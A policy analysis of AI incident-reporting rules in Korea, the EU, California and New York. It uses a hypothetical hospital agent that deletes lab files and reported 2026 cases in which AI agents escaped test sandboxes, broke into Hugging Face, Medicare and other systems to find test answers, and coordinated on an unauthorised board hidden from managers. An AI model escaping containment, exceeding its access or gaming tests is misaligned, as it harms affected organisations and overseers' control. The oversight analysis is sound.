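Suppose a software vendor in Seoul has built an agent, a program in which a model acts by itself, to maintain a hospital's computers. The agent uses the model that the company from the previous section began selling in October 2027. On the morning of Monday 1 November, a technician asks the agent to free disk space, and it deletes the files used to send laboratory results to the wards. The wards receive no results for six hours.

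The developer first needs a way to learn of the incident. Its logs might show an unusual burst of deletions, but not that doctors were waiting for blood tests. The hospital knows that and would probably complain to the vendor, which might not tell the developer. An outside researcher might have published an account of the same fault weeks earlier. Each source has only part of the information, so a developer that relies on its logs alone will miss a lot.

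The Code is the most specific about these sources. Besides collecting complaints and searching public sites, the company must watch for breaches of its usage restrictions and any incidents that result. It must also monitor any products it sells that are built on its own model, and tell deployers and users how to report an incident. Small companies can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring. Korea's Article 32 requires monitoring too, and the ministry's non-binding guidelines cover it, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Californian reporting provision that Kodama and Chen quote applies once a developer "discovers" an incident but sets no standard for how hard it must look, so on that provision alone a company could avoid reporting by not looking.

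Staff then triage the signals, sorting the few serious ones from the many trivial ones. They need to know whether anyone is still in danger, whether the model contributed, and whether the same thing could happen to another customer. The laws leave this step almost entirely to the company, but the result determines whether the company has to report at all. Staff should therefore write down what they knew and when, including their reasons for dismissing a signal. Without that record, the company will find it hard to show later that it did not knowingly delay reporting.

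Containment means stopping the harm. The developer could suspend the vendor's account, but if 30 other hospitals use the same agent, that might leave them with nothing to run their computers. Removing the agent's permission to delete files would be safer. Before changing anything, engineers should copy the logs, the agent's instructions and the exact version of the model. Otherwise they may fix the fault without finding out what it was. In Korea, a report on this first response would be due within a week of the initial report.

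Engineers can then look for the root causes of the failure, and there are often several. The technician's request was vague, the vendor had given the agent permission to delete anything, and the hospital had no backup of the files. The model may also have learned in training that finishing a task quickly earned a higher score than stopping to ask. The vendor can quickly correct the permissions itself, but it needs the developer to change the model's training.

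The EU and Korea ask for similar explanations. Under the Code, the company's reports must include a root-cause analysis, the chain of events, any patterns from monitoring since release, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. Korea's final report would cover the cause, the scale of the harm, follow-up measures such as removing remaining risk, and a plan to prevent a recurrence. The EU's request for patterns is a useful addition because a company that looks for them may find that the agent has deleted important files at four other hospitals, where staff restored them without complaining.

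The Code requires companies to keep their incident documentation for at least five years and to use data from serious incidents when they estimate risk. If the developer in this case had assumed that a careless deletion would set a customer back by an hour, it would have to revise that estimate.

### The deadlines

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's Draft Notice | That an incident has occurred | 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
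| | Its first response | 7 days after the initial report |
| | The results, including the cause | 15 days after the initial report |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of parameters | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
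| | Progress on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks |
| | Final report | 60 days after the incident is resolved |
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
| | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovering that risk |
| New York, from 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

On the afternoon of Wednesday 3 November, the vendor tells the developer that a patient has died after doctors waited hours for a blood result. Under the Korean draft, the initial report would be due by Thursday afternoon. If the developer files it then, the report on its first response would be due by 11 November and the final report by 19 November.

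If the same incident had happened elsewhere and met each law's definition, the deadline, counted from the same afternoon, would be 6 November in New York, 13 November in the EU and 18 November in California. Korean officials would have a full account of the incident, including its cause, one day after California's deadline for a first report.

Both later Korean deadlines run from the date of the initial report, which gives companies a small reason to delay it. A company that reports on Wednesday evening instead of Thursday afternoon would have to finish its investigation a day sooner. The ministry could remove this incentive by counting every deadline from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

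California's 24-hour rule works differently from Korea's. Patients were in immediate danger while the wards had no laboratory results, so a developer that knew this would have had 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency. By Wednesday the hospital had its results and the death had already happened, so the longer deadline would apply if no one else was in danger. Allowing more time after a death than before one makes sense because an emergency service can help only while there is still harm to prevent.

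Quick reports are useful for AI in general for a similar reason. Many companies build products on the same model, so a fault that appears in Seoul on Monday could appear in Busan on Tuesday. A regulator told on Monday evening can warn the other companies. The Australian government has apparently reached a similar conclusion. According to ZDNet Korea, it considered disclosure inadequate after OpenAI told it in September 2026 that an AI agent had intruded into a government website, and it now plans to make incident reports compulsory.

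BSA argues that Korea's 24-hour deadline is inconsistent with those in the EU and California. For the EU it cites Article 73 of the AI Act, which gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone may have died because of it, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Code's deadlines for systemic-risk models are a closer match for Korea's Article 32.

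The correction makes little difference, since the Code's shortest deadline is also 2 days. BSA is right that 24 hours is less time than the EU allows, and less than California allows unless someone is in immediate danger. It does not mention New York's 72-hour deadline, which is much closer to the Korean proposal. The deadlines for the final report differ more. Korea would require it about 16 days after the company learned of the incident, while the EU allows 60 days after the company has resolved the incident.

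### Has Korea adopted its deadlines?

The Notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, according to BSA's *Comments on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). ZDNet Korea's report of 14 November describes the duties in Article 32 but mentions neither a final notice nor a deadline for reporting incidents in Korea, though a short news report could easily leave these out. The draft's deadlines were probably not yet binding in mid-November, and the ministry may change them before they become binding.

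BSA says the draft adds a duty to report incidents. If that is correct, a covered company that had an accident before the ministry adopted a notice would have to deal with it under Article 32 but would not have to report it to the ministry within 24 hours. It might still have to describe the accident when it next submitted its results.

### When does the clock start?

The draft's 24 hours begin when the company becomes aware of the incident. BSA asks whether that means when the company first suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has occurred, or has confirmed it. The deadline could differ by weeks depending on which is meant.

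In the hospital case, the developer might have suspected a problem at 10 a.m. on Monday 1 November, when its software flagged the deletions. The initial report would then be due on Tuesday morning, before the developer knew that anyone had been hurt. The vendor's call on Wednesday afternoon gave it good reason to believe that a reportable incident had occurred. Confirmation is much harder to date, because whether a late blood result killed a patient is a medical question that the hospital might need months to answer.

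Suspicion would be a poor trigger for reporting because it would produce too many false reports. If a developer's software raises 50 alerts a day and one a month turns out to be a real incident, reporting every alert would mean filing about 1,500 reports for each real incident. The ordinary meaning of "aware" also suggests more certainty than suspicion.

BSA wants the duty to begin only once the company has confirmed a reportable incident. This would prevent false alarms, but it would reward companies for investigating slowly. A developer could truthfully say in March that it had not yet confirmed what happened in November, while other hospitals went on using the agent. According to BSA's own summary of Article 73, the EU sets a lower bar than confirmation, applying its 10-day deadline where a system "may have" caused a death.

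BSA also asks for a longer deadline for the initial report, and each request weakens the case for the other. Twenty-four hours is demanding if the period starts with a vague suspicion, but it is plenty of time to write to the ministry if the period starts only after the company has established what happened.

Reasonable belief is the best of the three. The ministry could limit the initial report to a few facts, such as the model, the place, the apparent harm and what the company has done so far, and let the company withdraw it if the belief proves wrong. BSA lists required contents for the final report but not for the initial one, so the ministry may already intend the initial report to be this brief.

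### What if only the deployer knows?

The hospital knew about the missing results immediately, but the developer might never have heard about them. BSA complains that the draft does not specify which company in such a chain must report. It argues that the ministry should not hold a company responsible for a missing report if the company had no reasonable way to learn of the incident.

The draft protects the developer to some extent, since the 24 hours for reporting don't start until the developer is aware of the incident. The more serious problem is that there may be no one who has to report it. Article 32 applies to the developer, or to a company that brings a model within the article by substantially modifying it. The vendor in Seoul only built a product on the model, and the hospital is only a "user" in Korean law, so both could keep quiet without violating the article.

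BSA's proposed standard is stricter than the draft in one respect. A company that never reads its complaints could say it was unaware of an incident, but it could hardly argue that it had no reasonable way of knowing. The ministry would do well to accept this suggestion because it would give developers a reason to look for incidents.

The EU's Code deals with part of the problem by making developers tell deployers and users where to report incidents. But this doesn't oblige a hospital to report, and one that fears a lawsuit may prefer not to. Developers can do more by contract, for example by requiring every vendor to tell them about a death or serious injury within 12 hours and to put the same term in its own contracts with customers. This works less well for a model that anyone can download, because the developer may not know who is using it.

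### Would vague terms cause too many reports?

BSA fears that companies unsure of the rules will report everything, leaving officials to search through many trivial reports for the few that matter. In its filing, BSA says the draft clearly sets a high threshold of severity, which is not entirely consistent with its warning that companies would have to report minor problems such as inaccurate output.

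Inaccurate output is a weak example for BSA's case, because a chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle has not infringed anyone's life, body or fundamental rights. On any sensible reading, no company would need to report it. Privacy is a much better example. If a model has 10 million conversations a day and reveals someone's private information in one of every 100,000 conversations, it commits 100 infringements a day, or 36,500 a year. With three reports for each, the ministry would receive about 110,000 documents a year from one company.

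Nobody at the ministry can want that, and officials would probably tell companies to ignore small infringements. But a company cannot safely rely on unwritten tolerance. The draft needs to set a minimum severity for harm to individuals, as it already does for public safety.

BSA suggests limiting reports to specified harms such as death, serious physical injury and major property damage. That rule would be clear and easy to apply, but it would leave out infringements of fundamental rights unless the ministry added some serious ones to the list. Without that addition, no report would be required if a model rejected 50,000 job applicants because of their age, or published the private conversations of a million people.

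Korea could keep such cases reportable without generating too many reports. It could follow the EU, which ties its category to existing legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so a company can ask its lawyers whether it has broken one. Or it could set a number, for example by requiring a report when an infringement affects more than 1,000 people. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, but a company could count the people affected to see whether it had to report.

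The word "body" has a similar problem. BSA asks whether it requires physical harm and, if so, how much. A bruise from a delivery robot might count, while severe depression after months of conversation with a chatbot might not. The EU's wording, "serious harm to health", would exclude the bruise and could include the depression.

### Is 15 days enough to find the cause?

BSA says 15 days is too short for companies to identify an incident's cause, measure the harm, remove the remaining risk and plan how to prevent a recurrence. It proposes that companies submit the final report as soon as practicable, with no fixed deadline.

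Some of this work takes only hours or days. If the agent deletes important files once in every 500 attempts at such a task, engineers need about 1,500 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen. With 100 copies running half-hour attempts at once, that takes less than eight hours. Showing that a repair has made the fault ten times rarer would take about 15,000 attempts without a failure, or roughly three days.

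Explaining the behaviour can take far longer. Engineers may find out within a week that the agent mistook the files for temporary ones, but still not know why the model makes that mistake or what else it might misidentify. If the remedy is to retrain the model, 15 days is too short, because a retrained model may need another full evaluation.

How reasonable the deadline is therefore depends on what the ministry means by a cause. A company can usually establish within 15 days that, for example, the vendor let the agent delete any file and the agent misjudged which files were temporary. The vendor can then fix the problem quickly by removing the permission, without waiting for a new model. Explaining how training produced the misjudgement might take six months, or might never be possible.

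The weakness of BSA's open-ended alternative is that the company would decide what was practicable, and reports on the worst incidents would be the most likely to take a long time. The EU's approach is better because a company can take as long as it needs to resolve an incident but must send an update at least every four weeks. Korea could keep its 15-day report for the facts and the immediate remedy, then ask for updates until the company has explained the rest.

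BSA adds that tight deadlines take people away from handling the emergency. The complaint is fair for a small company, where the engineer who writes the report may also be repairing the system. It is weaker for most companies that can afford to train a model above 10^26 FLOP.

### Could companies use their cybersecurity procedures?

Large software companies already have procedures for dealing with hackers. BSA asks the ministry to let them use these procedures to remove remaining risks after an AI incident and prevent a recurrence. It names two common models for such procedures, the Cybersecurity Framework from the US standards agency NIST and ISO/IEC 27035, an international standard for managing security incidents. BSA argues that many AI incidents involve security flaws or malicious attacks, so a separate process would add work without making anyone safer.

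A company's security team is well suited to handling the theft of a model, because it already does the work required, which is to find out how the thief got in, close the gap and check what else is missing. Much of its routine for handling alerts, preserving evidence and informing managers would also apply to other AI incidents.

The hospital case fits less well because the agent used permissions that the vendor had given it, so a security team would find no intruder. Repairs also differ. A programmer can often close a security hole by correcting a few lines of code, but retraining a model to be more careful about deleting files may make it overcautious elsewhere, and it may still occasionally delete the wrong file. The ministry could accept BSA's request, provided the team includes people who can study the model's behaviour and the final report still explains why the model acted as it did.

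## How would these rules have applied to the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that AI agents they were testing or training had broken into other organisations' computers. Enough dates are public to check three of these cases against the reporting rules. None of the three injured anyone.

The best-documented case began with an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped their isolated environment, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*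 (2026) adds that OpenAI made the connection only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

On 18 June, another OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the agent was a prototype in training that was researching public medical spending. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

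On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, some of which dated from April. A configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The German technology site Hardwareluxx reports in *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* that Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs.

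### Were the models covered?

Neither company has published the training compute of the models involved, so outsiders cannot confirm that any of them passed 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI describes the main model in the Hugging Face case, an internal prototype, as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. If GPT-5.6 Sol is above the threshold, the prototype probably is too.

California's SB 53 would cover a prototype of that size even if it was never for sale, because the law applies from the start of training (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*).

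The position in the EU is much less clear. The AI Act excludes models still in research, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the main prototype. Hardwareluxx reports that experts believe the Act does not apply to these tests for that reason. But a Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escapes its test environment and the escape affects the EU market.

The official has a reasonable case, because the Act's exemption for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The case is strongest for the Medicare incident, where the agent was apparently supposed to gather information from live websites. It is weaker for the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI meant the test to stay isolated, although the agents did reach real servers.

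GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is a better argument in the Hugging Face case. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two models in the test had already been released. According to OpenAI, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated part of the attack and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data to a public page. A company can hardly call a model a prototype when customers already use it, even if the company turned off some safeguards for a test.

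*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If the prototype had acted alone, the argument for reporting would have been weaker, though the damage could have been just as great. Whether the Anthropic breaches were reportable depends largely on which Claude models were already on the market when each test ran.

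Korea's Article 32 might have excluded the prototypes as well, since OpenAI was not offering them to others. Korean officials said in January that no model met the article's conditions. That claim would be harder to maintain after July, because agents that can break into one company's servers without being told to might also break into a hospital's. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 2027, so its deadline is included here only for comparison.

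### Was there anything to report if no one was injured?

The table sets aside the doubts about coverage and asks only whether each event fits the definitions of a reportable incident.

| Incident | California | EU | Korea's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguable, as deception of the developer | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, if the agents obtained personal data |
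| Medicare | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Probably not | Depends on the damage | Depends on the damage and on what counts as a malfunction |

California's other categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, so these events could qualify only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents in the Hugging Face case got around OpenAI's controls, but they could have done so without deceiving the company. They also exchanged messages on an improvised board that OpenAI had not authorised, and the managers who handled an earlier security incident did not know about the board. This comes closer to deception, although according to OpenAI the agents used the board to share their work, and one OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity in late May.

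If this was deception, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the rest of the Californian test was not met. The test excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, but this evaluation measured hacking. The behaviour must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI has publicly called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, so it would find it awkward to tell the state that the risk had barely changed.

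The argument for deception is much weaker in the other two cases. Anthropic's test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, so the Claude models did not have to break out of them to reach the internet. Public accounts of the Medicare case describe an agent that intruded on a government website, but they contain no sign that it misled OpenAI.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the Hugging Face intrusion fits the category of serious cybersecurity breaches well. The agents ran code on dozens of servers, and OpenAI (2026) called it a "platform-level compromise" in updates to its first public statement. The Medicare breach would be hard to call serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights, since it exposed general statistics and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described its direct implications as minor. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the AI Act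 leaves many terms in its definition vague or undefined, so a company has considerable room to decide that an event does not meet it.

Korea's draft might cover the Hugging Face intrusion as an infringement of privacy, but only if the "limited private data" that OpenAI says the agents obtained concerned individuals. The Medicare statistics did not concern individuals. Anthropic could also argue that its incident resulted from a staff mistake and not an AI malfunction, though the draft's phrase "similar cause" might cover such a mistake.

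The Medicare breach led the Australian government to plan a new law, but the breach would probably not have been reportable under any existing law. Those laws mostly define reportable incidents by harm that has already happened, while the government was worried about what the same behaviour could do next time.

### When did the clock start?

The reporting deadlines for the Hugging Face intrusion would most naturally run from 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. The first report would then have been due on 21 July under Korea's draft, 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the Code and 4 August in California. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, so it evidently knew enough by then to meet any of these deadlines, but a public statement does not replace a report to the authority.

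Korea's draft would also have required the full results by 5 August, 15 days after a first report on 21 July. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, three weeks after that deadline. This supports BSA's complaint that 15 days is too short for a complete investigation. But OpenAI had already explained in its 21 July statement what the agents had been looking for, which safeguards had been off during the test and what the company was changing, so a 15-day report limited to such facts would have been realistic.

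Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several chances to act. One team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. On 5 July, OpenAI's security staff opened an incident, repaired the affected system and let the tests resume, but they did not yet understand what the agents' behaviour meant for containment.

These signs could not have started the reporting period for the Hugging Face intrusion, because it had not happened yet. They were near misses, and none of the rules clearly required reporting them. A near-miss report on 5 July would have reached officials six days before the attack, but they could have prevented it only if they had read the report quickly and understood the signs better than OpenAI did.

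BSA's three possible triggers (suspicion, reasonable belief and confirmation) also don't specify whose knowledge counts. In this episode, the people who noticed the activity in May were not the ones responding in July. If any employee's knowledge counts, the reporting period may start before anyone who knows the reporting rules has heard of the event. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, a company can delay the start by passing bad news upwards slowly. A sensible rule would count what the company's incident staff knew, and what they would have known if colleagues had reported the event properly.

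Anthropic has not said when it found its first breach. Hardwareluxx suggests that the Hugging Face case prompted its review. If so, the review began on 16 July at the earliest, and Anthropic went public on 30 July, no more than 14 days later and within California's 15-day limit. The announcement would have met the Code's five-day limit only if Anthropic found the breaches on or after 25 July, but it had also told Commission officials before the announcement. By the time such a review could have begun, the April breaches had gone unnoticed for more than ten weeks, which would not count toward any reporting deadline.

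The date of awareness matters most in the Medicare case, where OpenAI has said only that it learned of the breach in August. The table assumes that the event was reportable and compares the 10 September notice with each deadline, using the first and last days on which OpenAI could have learned of the breach.

| Deadline | Due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Due if OpenAI learned on 31 August | Notice on 10 September |
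|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, Korea's draft | 2 August | 1 September | 9 to 39 days late |
| 72 hours, New York | 4 August | 3 September | 7 to 37 days late |
| 5 days, EU Code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August | 5 September | 5 to 35 days late |
| 15 days, California | 16 August | 15 September | Between 25 days late and 5 days early |

If OpenAI learned of the breach in August, it would have missed the three shorter deadlines. It would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it learned on 26 August or later, because 15 days after 26 August is 10 September.

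The notice came 84 days after the breach. Even if OpenAI found out on 1 August, 44 days had already passed, so at most 40 days of the delay, less than half, came after the company knew. If it found out on 31 August, only 10 did. A strict reporting deadline can shorten only that part of the delay. The rest depends on how closely a company watches its agents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a check for misaligned activity (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended), according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC's reporting. An earlier check might have saved more time than a shorter deadline.

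### What did the companies actually report?

There is no public filing with California's Office of Emergency Services about any of the three incidents. OpenAI or Anthropic may have filed one without announcing it, or may have concluded that none of the four categories applied.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but the suit does not settle whether the company had to report it. CBS News reports claims of public nuisance and unfair competition based on how OpenAI secured and monitored its tests, but does not mention a failure to report the attack. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office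 calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

More is known about what the companies told the EU's AI Office. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed Brussels before going public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. They were describing direct contact, and no formal incident report on any of the three cases is public.

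The Commission distinguishes between being in touch with a company and receiving a formal report from it, as two other incidents show. In the first, thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for developers as a notice board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed OpenAI had submitted an incident report but would not say when. In the second, known as the RubyGems incident, a spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office was in touch with OpenAI but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). Euractiv adds that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

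A formal report is more useful to officials than a conversation because it must cover specified points. The Commission has published a template for systemic-risk models, and it states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should make companies slightly more willing to file a report, though a company facing a lawsuit over the same event may still prefer to phone officials instead.

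The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays Euronews. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

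In the Medicare case, any report under the existing laws would have gone to regulators outside Australia. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach to California, the AI Office and the Korean minister on the day it found out, Australian officials might still have heard nothing. Those laws require reports to the regulator, and their definitions and deadlines don't cover notifying the organisation whose systems an agent has broken into. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament in October that notifying was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to CNA.

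### Australia's review and planned law

The Australian government ordered a rapid review of the Medicare breach, and on 10 November Albanese announced that it had accepted all 18 recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government published the recommendations but withheld the full review, apparently for national security reasons.

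Albanese said AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. Frontier companies that want to operate in Australia would also have to manage serious risks, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and let outsiders evaluate their models, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. A new regulator would enforce these duties, and the government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations. The review also suggested a criminal offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent.

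The Australian government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, and ZDNet Korea notes that it has yet to set the detailed criteria and timetable. It has not said how it will decide which companies count as frontier developers, so it is unclear whether Australia will adopt a compute threshold. The government has not set the reporting period either, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

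The plan's main advantage over the existing laws is that it would require companies to report misaligned behaviour even if no serious harm resulted. The Medicare breach would clearly qualify. Because the plan covers development as well as deployment, a company could not easily argue that a prototype was exempt.

"Misaligned behaviour" could include almost anything, so Australia could face the same mass of trivial reports that BSA fears in Korea. OpenAI says that current leading models sometimes cheat on their tasks, for instance by finding the answers on public websites. Parliament could instead require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to a computer system outside the company. That rule would have covered all three incidents of 2026 without anyone having to measure the harm, but it would not have covered the warning signs inside OpenAI in May and early July.

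HeadTopics reports that companies would probably receive some protection from penalties if they report on time. This is a good idea because a company that expects punishment for whatever it finds has a reason not to look for old breaches. Anthropic found its three by searching through past tests that it could have left alone.

The government also has to make sure that someone reads the reports. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says OpenAI sent its notice about Medicare to a low-level public email inbox. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, then took four days to investigate and alert the country's cyber intelligence agency. That is four times as long as a 24-hour rule would give a company to send its report. Albanese says the national AI standards due by the end of 2026 will specify a proper channel for these notices.

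## Who checks compliance, and what are the penalties?

The table shows the largest fine that a developer with $20 billion of annual turnover could face under each law, and how long the developer would take to earn that amount.

| Law | Largest fine | Share of turnover | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Article 32 | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 0.0001% | Half a minute |
| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
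| California | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | 0.005% or 0.015% | 26 or 79 minutes |

California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the EU's maximum. Korea would have to fine the developer about 30,000 times.

### Korea: an order first, then a small fine

A developer submits the results of its Article 32 work to the science ministry, which can investigate the company and order it to correct or suspend a violation. The ministry can impose the fine only if the company ignores the order, and the Act has no criminal penalties, according to The Korea Herald. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would therefore owe no fine if it did the work once the ministry ordered it to.

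The ministry has also suspended investigations and fines for at least a year from 22 January 2026. ZDNet Korea reported that it made an exception for cases such as fatal accidents and grave human rights violations. If an AI agent's mistake killed a hospital patient during the suspension, the ministry could still investigate. The exception probably would not cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

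The suspension could end on 22 January 2027. Officials said they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions, but the ministry does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026. The ministry's unfinished rules are a reason to expect an extension. In September it was still revising its guidelines on high-impact AI, aiming to finish in January and by mid-2027 at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). If that work runs late, companies could face fines under guidelines the ministry is about to replace. The agent incidents of 2026 are a reason to let the suspension end, at least for frontier developers.

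The Act also provides a legal basis for an AI Safety Institute to oversee safety assessments. The ministry issues the orders and fines, so the institute's influence on how Article 32 is enforced will depend on whether officials ask it to check a developer's results or just file them themselves.

A foreign company's domestic representative gives the ministry someone in the country who can answer for the company. According to the International Trade Administration, a company below the revenue and user thresholds must still appoint one if it has been fined for ignoring a ministry order. A small foreign developer could therefore need a representative only after it had defied the ministry, when it would be least likely to appoint one.

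Korea's privacy regulator has a similar rule and has enforced it by publicly naming 16 global companies whose appointments did not comply, according to Mondaq's *Amendments To Korea’s Personal Information Protection Act*. The science ministry could do the same at little cost.

### The EU: questions, tests and then fines

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents from providers of general-purpose models, get access to their models for testing and require them to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that the office can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the office can restrict a model's access to the market.

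The maximum fine is €15 million for providers with annual turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with €50 million of turnover, that is 30% of annual sales, ten times the share that a large company risks. California, by contrast, fines only large frontier developers.

Testing lets the Commission check a provider's claims. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires any request for access to a model to give reasons, set a deadline and state the fines for refusing. A separate regulation sets out the procedure, including how the Commission picks independent experts and how a company can answer preliminary findings before a fine. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

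The law firm CMS reports that the draft of that regulation let the Commission demand a model's source code and parameters, as well as access to the computers that run it. Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026) reports that the adopted version also provides for access through APIs, the interfaces that let other programs send requests to a model. An API is enough to repeat many of a provider's tests, but testing what the model can do without its refusals usually requires the parameters or a special version from the provider.

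The AI Office has so far relied on requests for information. It sent the first formal ones on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says the office had been very cooperative until then and now expects companies to have their documents ready.

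On 6 November, the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the year's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

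The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

In November, Virkkunen spoke of opening investigations as a possible next step, which suggests that the earlier requests to the two companies were not an investigation, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had described them as one. By late November, the Commission had apparently announced no formal proceedings, model evaluation or fine over the incidents.

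Several campaign groups want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they ask for the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to verify what providers declare, including how much compute they used. This is sensible because a provider that understates its total could avoid the systemic-risk duties. The Commission could compare the declared figure with a cloud company's records, but no such records would exist for a developer that uses its own chips.

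A business that builds a product on another company's model can complain to the European Commission if it believes the model's provider has broken the rules (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Such a business may notice a fault before officials do, but it may also hesitate to accuse a supplier it cannot easily replace.

A developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model answers to the AI Office for both the product and the model. Amendments in July 2026 gave the Commission exclusive supervision of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. Draft procedures for these cases would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). These powers cover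 duties on systems, so they add to the rules for systemic-risk models.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, and the public can read each large developer's safety framework. A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million, according to Kodama and Chen.

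The statute is unclear about how to count violations. If a company promised to restrict a model's cyber abilities and then sold them to everyone for 100 days, the state might claim one violation or 100. The maximum penalty would be $1 million for one violation and $100 million for 100.

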